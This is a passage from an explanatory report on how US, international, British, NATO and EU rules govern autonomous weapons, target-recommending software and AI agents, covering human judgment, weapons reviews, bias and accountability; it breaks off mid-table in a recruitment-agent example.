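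A semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, suggest them to the operator, rank them and time the shot, provided the operator keeps control over which ones to attack. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. For these, the armed forces rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the missile's sensor switches on. If an ambulance drives into view at that moment, the missile may hit it, even though a person selected the original target.

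### How much human judgment is enough

The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

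According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and it does not have to include control at the moment of firing. A commander might study the valley, confirm that civilians have left, limit the drone to two hours and ten square kilometres, then release it. That could be enough judgment even if nobody sees the tanks before the drone fires. The directive therefore permits weapons with a human in, on or out of the loop.

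The directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else to stop or ask the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements resemble those in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but the drone's operator may have nothing left to do after launch.

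### Testing, approval and waivers

Every weapon the directive covers needs a legal review and realistic testing, including against enemies who adapt. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and check that the safety features still work after software changes. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". According to the glossary, this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

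Some autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and before entering service. The first approval must come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's second-highest military officer). For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, whether the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

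Many weapons are exempt from this senior review:

| Example | Type under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a tank column the operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Gun on a crewed ship that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| The same gun, set to select and shoot people | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
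| Drone that searches for any tank of a certain model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Jammer that selects and disables enemy drones without physical force | Autonomous | No |
| Separate software that recommends targets | Probably not a weapon system | Directive does not apply |

The exemption for defensive guns covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. A commander can't later switch a ship's gun to shooting people without specific approval.

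The armed service that wants a weapon submits it for review, so in practice it must first judge whether a review is necessary. It can ask a Pentagon working group for advice. Department guidance is supposed to require a written record when a weapon is exempt from review, much as EU providers must document why their system is not high-risk. The public does not normally see either record.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The general requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment still apply, but a waiver removes an important safeguard, because officials outside the service use the senior review to check that the service has met those requirements. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver can last.

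### Software that recommends targets

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and autonomous systems that are not weapons. It also excludes mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. The directive therefore does not require approval for a program that breaks into an enemy's air-defence network and chooses which computers to disable, or for an unarmed drone that finds targets for others to attack.

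The exclusion of systems that are not weapons matters most for decision-support systems. Suppose an army's software analyses satellite images and intercepted calls to rank 90 buildings by how likely they are to contain ammunition. It mistakes pallets of tinned food in a warehouse for crates of shells and ranks the warehouse near the top. An officer has half an hour to review the list, or 20 seconds per building. The officer approves the warehouse as a target, and a pilot bombs it.

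An officer approved the target and a pilot dropped the bomb, so no autonomous weapon was involved. The directive's rules on testing and understandable controls did not apply to the software. The law of war still applied to the officer and the pilot, and the Pentagon's general AI principles applied to the software, but neither sets a minimum time for reviewing a recommendation.

A drone with the same ranking function built into its targeting system would be at least semi-autonomous. It would need testing and a legal review, but it would not need the senior review if an operator kept control over selecting each target. The rules therefore depend on where the software runs, even if the officer sees the same list and relies on it just as heavily.

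The directive arguably already covers some of this software, because it uses the department's dictionary definition of a "weapon system", which includes a weapon's related equipment. Software that sends coordinates straight to one type of gun might count as part of the gun's system. The argument is weaker for software that serves a whole headquarters and could support an air strike, a ground raid or no attack at all.

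Even for software inside a weapon, the directive does not define what counts as an operator keeping control over target selection. It has no equivalent of the EU regulators' test for token human involvement, although a reviewer could object that an operator who accepts every target the machine suggests is not exercising appropriate judgment.

### What Congress has enacted

Congress sets much of its military policy in the yearly National Defense Authorization Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, three of these acts require the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons:

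- The act for 2024 requires it to tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and to explain why.
- The act for 2025 requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, until the end of 2029.
- The act for 2026 requires it to report any waiver under the directive.

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to notify the committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must include the Pentagon's reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the yearly report.

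These rules require reporting, but none of them legally requires human judgment. The committees may learn of a waiver only after the weapon is in use. Weapons exempt from senior review don't need a waiver, so the committees receive no notice of them under the waiver rule. The rule also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the Pentagon can't avoid it by renaming the policy. But if a new directive abolished the senior review, there would be no waivers to report, and Congress would depend on the yearly report and the notice that the directive had changed.

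The 2026 act contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to LawAI, a legal research group. One sets up a committee of senior officials to write policy on advanced AI, and another requires a standard way to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses. These provisions could eventually lead to better testing of targeting software, but they leave the policy's content largely to the Pentagon.

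Congress has also set a US policy on AI and nuclear weapons, though not an outright ban. The 2025 act says AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action, but it attaches no penalty. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear strategy went further by promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions, but a later administration can drop that strategy without Congress's approval.

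### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, remove unnecessary barriers to using it, and make sure that it is reliable and "controllable". It defines "controllable" as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. That is close to human oversight, but the memorandum does not specify who must monitor a system or whether a person must approve any particular action.

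The memorandum required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policies. The memorandum does not specify whether to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or the senior review. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare.

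No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it. The 2024 act requires it to tell the defence committees about any change, but not the public. The 2023 text therefore appears to be the latest public version.

The Pentagon is preparing to use far more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon aims to have a new command for drones and other unmanned systems working by October 2027. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

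### What happened to the 2024 framework

Intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA, are not subject to Directive 3000.09. Their main AI rules came from President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, and its accompanying framework. The framework, which also covered the Pentagon, prohibited some uses of AI, including removing the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. For "high-impact" uses, it required agencies to assess the risks, test the system and train the people overseeing it.

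Trump's memorandum "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework existed to carry out Biden's memorandum, so the natural reading is that both ended on the same day. Agencies may still follow internal policies they wrote under the framework, since Trump's memorandum tells them to update their policies only after new guidance arrives.

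The new guidance is supposed to include a policy for AI in national security systems, also due by 3 September. The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies, such as those in M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". Those rules require testing and suitable human oversight, so the policy could restore much of what the framework contained, though it could also leave most of it out. It is unclear whether the policy has been issued, and a classified annex to the memorandum may contain further rules.

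The privacy organisation EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting Americans' rights. But unlawful surveillance was already forbidden, and the old framework also had safeguards for lawful uses. Replacing the framework so abruptly is also hard to defend, because the White House could have kept it in force until the new policy was ready.

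### Contracts with AI companies

Trump's memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule came after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons.

The government's concern is understandable, because a soldier's targeting software should not stop working when a supplier objects to a war. But under the rule, a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault cannot switch the software off itself and would have to persuade the government to act. The memorandum does not specify whether a model that refuses certain requests, such as choosing people to attack, would count as blocking use.

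Where the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can make exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The memorandum gives no outsider a right to enforce it in court, but a company that signs one of the new clauses is bound by its contract. It could therefore be easier for the government to enforce its access to an AI system than for anyone else to enforce limits on how the government uses that system.

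### Bias and explanation

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to follow them. The two closest to the duties in civilian law are the "equitable" principle, which calls for "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", and the "traceable" principle, which calls for staff to understand the technology and be able to audit its methods and data sources.

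The first principle does not require a bias audit. Suppose targeting software wrongly marks 40 of every 1,000 civilians in one district as fighters but only 10 of every 1,000 in another, perhaps because the developers had fewer images of how people in the first district dress. A conscientious tester would look for such a gap, but neither the principle nor the directive requires the comparison, sets a maximum acceptable gap or requires an independent auditor.

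Traceability helps the people who run the system. The directive also requires weapons to use technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can explain. That could help an investigator find out why software mistook a warehouse's tinned food for shells, but it does not entitle the warehouse's owner to an explanation. Military secrecy is a good reason to withhold an explanation from an enemy during a war, but a weaker one years later or when the victim is an ally.

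Superiors can enforce the principles inside the Pentagon. Before an AI weapon that needs senior review enters service, the reviewers must verify that its use will be consistent with the principles, and they can refuse approval if it won't be. Congress can ask questions and withhold money. But the principles give an injured civilian no grounds to sue, and a defence secretary could replace them with another memorandum.

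### The Senate committee's proposal

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a framework that would put many of these rules into statute. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require systems to let human operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack. Fail-safe mechanisms would have to allow manual control, and systems would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

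The framework would also create a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be especially useful because a single unit may dismiss a strange error, while a central database could show that ten units had seen the same one. The committee would ban using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so software could still help choose what a nuclear missile would hit.

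Much of the framework comes from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would have left the Pentagon much discretion. It divides weapons into two levels according to the risk to human life if they fail, but does not specify what the human must do at either level. It forbids lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would turn the directive's phrase into law without making it much clearer.

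The bill would also change who approves weapons. The directive requires three officials to agree, but under the bill the under secretary for research and engineering would verify weapons and would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before a weapon entered service. This would give one official more power to approve a risky weapon. The bill would improve on the directive by making each verification expire after three years, since approvals under the directive have no expiry date.

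The bill would allow an exemption from its main requirements for a weapon that nobody continuously monitors. The defence secretary would first have to review the weapon, find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and notify Congress. The exemption would take effect only if no defence committee objected within 30 days.

It is unclear whether the bill would close the gap for software that recommends targets. The bill covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which would seem to include such software, but its exceptions repeat the directive's exclusion of autonomous systems that are not weapons. A court or a Pentagon lawyer would have to decide which provision prevails.

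The bill also weakens the Pentagon's ethical principles as it turns them into law. It replaces the "equitable" principle's call for steps to minimise bias with a call for steps to ensure accuracy, but software that is right 98 per cent of the time overall may still make most of its mistakes about one ethnic group. The bill keeps the requirement to understand the technology but leaves out the reference to auditable methods and data sources.

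### Did the framework survive?

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of a compromise with the House on 8 December 2026, but it is not yet clear whether the autonomous weapons framework survived the negotiations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists no such framework among its sections on procurement and research. This is weak evidence, because the framework would amend acquisition law, which these acts usually cover in a later part.

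Similar measures had some support in the House, where a list of provisions from the Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and an update of the policy on autonomous systems. Negotiators could have combined those with the Senate's version or dropped both. Either way, the compromise text is still a bill.

### Flexible judgment or fixed rules

The best argument for a flexible standard is that weapons work in very different conditions. A missile flying at one kilometre per second reaches a ship 20 seconds after radar detects it 20 kilometres away. If ten arrive together, a sailor who had to approve each shot would have two seconds per missile. Requiring a human in the loop could get the crew killed without protecting any civilians, since the targets are missiles over the sea.

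Jamming creates a similar problem, because an operator cannot approve anything once an enemy has cut communications. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could still work in those conditions. The US government also argued in 2018 that automated targeting can hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That is plausible for some weapons, but each one has to be shown to do so in realistic conditions, so the argument is as much a reason for strict testing as for autonomy.

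The first argument for a statute is that the present rules are easy to change. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive, and the president gave it 90 days to do so. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged lawmakers to put robust safeguards in the 2027 act. A statute would survive a change of defence secretary, and the Pentagon could not waive it unless Congress allowed that.

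A statute can also allow for differences between weapons. Congress could let the Pentagon decide how much human judgment a ship's gun needs while requiring every system to record how it selected its targets. Keeping those records and reporting failures afterwards would not slow down the sailor firing the gun, so the argument for flexibility does not justify leaving these duties to a policy that the Pentagon can change.

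It is also weak for software that produces lists of targets over hours or days. An officer in a headquarters reviewing 90 buildings is not facing an incoming missile, and could usually spend more than 20 seconds on each. Congress could require testing and a meaningful review for this software without affecting missile defence.

Any statute would need people to enforce it. The Senate framework relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association reports that the department proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds in its 2026 request.

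## What does international law require of autonomous weapons?

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 a UN conference failed to agree to negotiate one. The general law of war still applies. It requires armed forces to attack only military targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions. Most states must also review new weapons before using them. These rules do not expressly require bias tests, explanations or human approval of each attack, and governments disagree about how much human control the rules imply.

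Some older treaties cover landmines, which *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off and nobody decides to fire. The paper is by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions. A 1997 treaty bans mines designed to be triggered by people, but the United States, Russia, China and India never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left.

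### What the general rules demand

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions are customary law as well as treaty law, so they apply to every side in a war, whichever treaties it has joined. They therefore apply to the commander in the earlier example, who checks that civilians have left a valley and then sends in a drone for two hours to destroy any tank of a certain model.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are also protected. A tank is a military objective by its nature, so a drone that reliably recognises tanks can probably comply. A lorry is harder to classify, because it may be a lawful target when it carries shells but not when it carries flour. People are harder still, because a man with a rifle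 could be a fighter, a shepherd or a soldier about to surrender. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no ratio. Destroying a tank beside an occupied house might be lawful while the tank is holding up an advance but unlawful an hour later, when the enemy has retreated, even though the tank would look the same to a drone both times.

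Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, which include verifying targets, choosing weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, warning civilians if circumstances permit, and cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a family returned to the valley after an hour and sheltered beside a tank, whether the commander broke the law would depend on whether anyone could have foreseen their return and whether it was feasible to watch the valley and recall the drone. The ICRC argues that a commander cannot excuse a missed precaution by saying the drone was too fast to stop if another available weapon would have allowed that precaution.

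In the ICRC's view, the commander must judge in advance every strike an autonomous weapon might make, which is realistic only with tight limits on its targets, area and time. Many current weapons stay within such limits. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that almost all of these weapons have a human on the loop. It worries that armed forces are now loosening those limits.

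### Who must review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol has 174 parties, including Russia, China and the UK, but not the United States, India or Israel. The US still reviews its weapons as a matter of national policy, and its Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous ones.

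Researchers have confirmed a formal review procedure in only about 20 states. The true number may be higher, since Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews or disclose how they conduct them. It doesn't require an independent reviewer either, so a two-page memo by an army lawyer could count as a review, and outsiders would have no way of knowing how thorough it was.

Article 36 may cover more than the American directive. The phrase "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", so it arguably includes software that ranks buildings for an officer to bomb. States disagree on this, and the ICRC's paper doesn't cover decision-support systems.

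Software also makes it harder to know when a review is finished. According to the ICRC, a state must repeat the review if a change alters how a weapon works or what effects it has. If a supplier improved a drone's target recognition every two weeks, that could mean 26 reviews a year. A weapon that kept learning during a battle would change before anyone could review it.

### Does the law already require human control?

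Additional Protocol I places some of its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC concludes that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this judgment to a machine. The ICRC also considers it difficult, if not impossible, to use autonomous weapons against people lawfully, because a person's behaviour and legal status can change quickly.

Governments have mostly set out their positions in a group of experts that has met since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Many of the states that want a treaty share much of the ICRC's reading. In 2022, 70 states told the UN General Assembly that people must exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" over weapons to comply with the law. In 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that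 they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft text (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

The United States rejects the idea that the law requires human control as such. In its 2018 paper to the group, it argued that the important question was whether a weapon does what its commander and operator intend. A guided missile that corrects its own course may leave the operator with less control than an unguided shell, but it is more likely to hit the intended target.

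Russia accepts that people should control these weapons but says each state should decide how. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a 2024 working paper in which Russia argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

China has supported a ban on a narrow class of weapons. Its 2018 paper described these weapons as having no human intervention at any stage, being impossible to stop and having indiscriminate effects, among other features. The drone in the valley would fall outside that definition if it had an off switch. Such a ban would restrict armies very little, because few commanders want a weapon they cannot stop.

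India has called a binding treaty premature. It prefers to keep the discussion in the CCW, where every party can block a decision. In 2023 it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

The ICRC and the United States are closer than the argument over "control" suggests. Neither says that a person must approve every strike, and both accept that a commander can exercise judgment before launch. They disagree about how tightly the law limits what happens after that. The ICRC argues persuasively that somebody must assess the possible strikes in advance, because otherwise nobody would have applied the law. Its case that existing law rules out nearly all autonomous attacks on people is weaker. For example, an army might set up a gun to fire at anyone who enters a fenced minefield that civilians cannot reach. The gun might fail to recognise a surrender, but it is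 not obvious that every such use would be unlawful. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about the limits and wants a treaty to settle them.

### How bias and opaque software could break the law

The last section described targeting software that wrongly marks 40 of every 1,000 civilians as fighters in one district but 10 in another. Suppose each district also has 50 fighters, of whom the software correctly marks 45.

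| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters marked | 45 | 45 |
| Civilians marked | 40 | 10 |
| Civilians as a share of those marked | 47% | 18% |

The software classifies 97 per cent of the 2,100 people correctly, but nearly half of those it marks as targets in the first district are civilians. An officer who knew this and attacked relying only on the software would be failing to verify the targets.

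Bias can distort the proportionality assessment too. If a program learned to count people mainly from images of adults, it might miss most of the children in a building and estimate three occupants when there are nine. The officer would then weigh the attack's expected military advantage against only a third of the likely deaths.

A wrong output does not automatically mean that someone broke the law, because the legality of a commander's decision depends on the information reasonably available at the time. The first unexpected error might be an honest mistake. It is much harder to excuse a tenth error, or even a first if the army could easily have tested the software on people from the district where it was used and chose not to.

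In 2025 Laura Bruun and Marta Bo of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examined these risks in both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, and concluded that bias could undermine compliance with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Their legal analysis does not measure how often this happens. Armed forces rarely publish error rates for different groups, so outsiders cannot easily measure it either.

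The law of war also forbids "adverse distinction", which means applying its protections less favourably to people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion. It is unclear how far this rule covers unintended differences in error rates between groups. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) lists algorithmic bias among its reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. A ban would remove the problem for those weapons, but not for software that gives a human a list of people to target.

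Customary law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that this ban covers any weapon whose output its users cannot understand, predict or explain, because using it would be "tantamount to blind firing". It says weapons that learn during an attack are likely to be unlawful for the same reason.

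The argument is stronger for prediction than for explanation. If a missile hits the right ship in 999 of 1,000 realistic tests, its operators can predict what it will do even if nobody can explain how its software weighs each pixel. But tests never cover everything that happens in a war. A program that had learned to spot tanks partly by the snow around them could pass every winter trial and then fail in spring, though an engineer who understood how it worked might find the fault before then.

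No treaty expressly requires a weapons review to test for bias or explainability. Article 36 requires states only to determine whether the weapon would be lawful, and lets each state choose its method. A careful reviewer would still need to know whether the weapon makes more mistakes about some groups than others, since that affects whether soldiers can use it lawfully. The ICRC considers that a reviewer must also be able to understand, predict and explain the weapon. A state that disagreed could approve the weapon without disclosing that it had done so.

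Buyers have some influence before a review begins. According to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, a SIPRI report on military procurement identifies the stage at which armed forces specify how people will interact with a weapon. An army could add a bias test to the contract at that stage, though no treaty requires it to.

### What the UN draft would add

The most detailed public proposals from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) are in its draft *Rolling text* (2025). The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the target's characteristics beforehand. This definition would therefore include the drone in the valley.

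The draft would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and recommends several ways to provide it:

- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission settings;
- making sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself;
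- using it only against military objects.

The last of these could stop armies from aiming autonomous weapons at people, but the draft says states "should" take these measures, which is weaker than "must". Human Rights Watch objected that the text did not clearly prohibit weapons that lack human control.

The draft would have states take steps to prevent and mitigate bias "as much as possible", including in datasets, and it uses the same phrase for automation bias. It recommends training for operators and controls they can understand, but gives injured civilians no right to an explanation. States would have to use their own internal procedures to investigate incidents that might involve violations.

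This version dates from December 2025, and the group kept changing it. ICRC (2026) urged states in August not to weaken or narrow the definition. According to United Nations (2026), the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress the group had made.

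### The votes in New York and the vote that never came in Geneva

The General Assembly decides by majority, so a few states cannot block it. Its resolutions on these weapons have passed easily:

| Resolution | Adopted | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 79/62 | December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 80/57 | December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Russia opposed all three resolutions. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third. None of the resolutions requires any state to change its weapons, so a government gives up little by voting for one. According to JURIST, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, well below the number that voted for the resolutions.

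The CCW works by consensus, and its 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the calls for a binding protocol. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covered the technology.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night of talks. The majority first offered to drop the commitment to a protocol and negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the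 reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draw up an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Løvold, who wants binding rules, thinks either Russia or the United States can stop this process at any time. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward". The Swiss view has some merit, because the group's previous task was only to formulate "elements" of an instrument. But the new task still requires consensus, and the same two governments can refuse to make the result binding.

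Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would probably get a stronger text, since no single country could veto it. But a treaty applies only to the states that join, and those most likely to stay out include some of the countries developing these weapons. The ICRC argues that early bans work best, and cites the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before anyone had used such lasers in battle. That precedent is less relevant here because armed forces already use autonomous weapons and see more military value in them than in blinding lasers.

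### What British and NATO policies require

The EU's AI Act excludes military uses, so defence policies are the closest European equivalent to its duties. The UK's November 2024 Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, is an internal directive on how Ministry of Defence staff should apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI. NATO's six principles of responsible use, which its members adopted in 2021, are a political commitment.

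| | UK, JSP 936 | NATO principles |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Clear human responsibility and means of control throughout a system's life | Human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system |
| Explanation | Relevant staff must understand the system and its output | AI should be appropriately understandable and transparent |
| Bias | Staff must actively reduce the risk of bias and harm | Members take active steps to minimise unintended bias |
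| Independent bias audit | Not required | Not required |
| Explanation for people affected | Not required | Not required |

JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence, including software that only recommends targets, which Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover. It requires each main defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI ethics, and staff must assess a project's ethical risks. An official therefore has to answer for a biased targeting program even if a human makes the final decision. But JSP 936 does not set a maximum error rate or require a person to approve each attack, and the ministry can rewrite it without asking Parliament.

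NATO's principles leave members even more discretion. In 2022 the alliance set up a review board to help turn the principles into practical standards, but the board cannot stop a member from using a weapon. The principles also call for AI to comply with international law, which already binds members.

Neither policy gives an injured civilian or an outside regulator a way to enforce it. Members of Parliament can question British ministers about JSP 936, and a British court can sometimes hold a ministry to a policy it has published. But a claimant would first have to discover that AI had helped choose the target, and the ministry could resist disclosing that on security grounds.

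## Do the rules cover AI agents and general-purpose models?

Existing rules cover an AI agent when it does something they regulate, such as rejecting a job applicant. But most of them assume a system with a fixed purpose, so it is often unclear which company is responsible for an agent and which of its actions count as a decision. Separate laws on the most powerful AI models require developers to manage and report serious risks, but none requires a person to supervise what an agent does.

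An AI agent pursues a goal by planning its own steps and using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Most agents run on a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task. The warehouse company's CV software had one purpose and produced one score per applicant, whereas an agent might book lorries in the morning and recruit staff in the afternoon. Each job might involve hundreds of small actions that don't look much like decisions.

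### An agent fills a vacancy

Suppose the warehouse company, based in the EU, gives an agent access to its email and tells it to find a night-shift supervisor. The agent looks at 5,000 public profiles and messages 300 people, of whom 125 apply. It ranks the applicants, offers interviews to the top 50 and rejects the other 75.

| Step | High-risk under the EU's draft guidelines? | Solely automated decision under the GDPR? | Where a person could intervene | What an auditor could measure |
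|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing 300 of 5,000 profiles | Yes | Unclear | Check the search criteria and the list | Share of each group chosen |
| Messaging them | Yes, as part of the whole | Probably not | Approve the message | Who received it and who replied |
| Ranking 125 applicants | Yes | Yes, if the ranking largely settles the result | Read CVs before seeing the ranking | Each group's scores, and repeat tests of the same CV |
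| Rejecting 75 | Yes | Yes | Hold the emails for review | Impact ratio and wrongly rejected applicants |
| Scheduling interviews | Not if a separate tool does only this | No | Change a time | Whether disabled applicants got the adjustments they requested |

The second column follows the European Commission's non-binding draft guidelines from May 2026. Under these guidelines, searching for and ranking candidates is high-risk even if a recruiter can overrule the result, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose.

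The draft exempts tools that only schedule interviews or acknowledge applications, but an agent that also ranks people normally doesn't qualify. The draft treats linked parts as a whole if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and it expressly applies this rule to agents. Without this rule, a vendor could split a ranking system into six harmless-looking modules and claim an exemption for each.

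This approach is harder to apply when nobody designed the combination. During its search, the agent might choose to use an outside service that checks people's employment history. Because the company asked the agent to recruit, a regulator would probably count the check as part of a high-risk system. But the service's developer may not have known anyone was using it for hiring.

### Who is the provider?

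Up to three companies could share responsibility: the one that makes the model, the one that builds the agent and the warehouse company that uses the agent. If the builder sells its product as a recruitment agent, it is the provider under the AI Act and the warehouse company is the deployer.

According to the European Commission's draft, if the maker of a general office agent presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent's intended purpose includes those uses. The maker is then the provider of a high-risk system.

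If the maker does exclude recruitment clearly and everywhere, the warehouse company may become the provider by using the agent for recruitment anyway. It would then have a provider's duties for a system it did not design. The Act normally requires the original maker to help with information and technical access, but not if the maker clearly ruled out high-risk use. The company would then have no right to that help, which would make its duties harder to carry out.

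One typed instruction may not be enough to turn a user into a provider. The Act refers to modifying a system's intended purpose, and a company could argue that it used the agent without modifying anything. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this part of the Act. In the meantime, the safest choice for an employer is an agent whose maker accepts that it is for recruitment.

### What the human and the auditor would miss

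Article 14 of the AI Act requires stronger oversight for more autonomous systems, but doesn't specify which of an agent's actions need approval. A recruiter who spent ten seconds on each of the 5,000 profiles would need almost 14 hours, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent. She could more realistically check the list of 300 people before the agent messages them, and the 75 rejections before it sends them. She could then reverse the rejection of an applicant whose experience the agent had misread. But she would not notice a good candidate among the 4,700 people the agent never contacted unless she also sampled that group.

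An auditor who started with the applicants would have the same problem. Suppose the results were as follows:

| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
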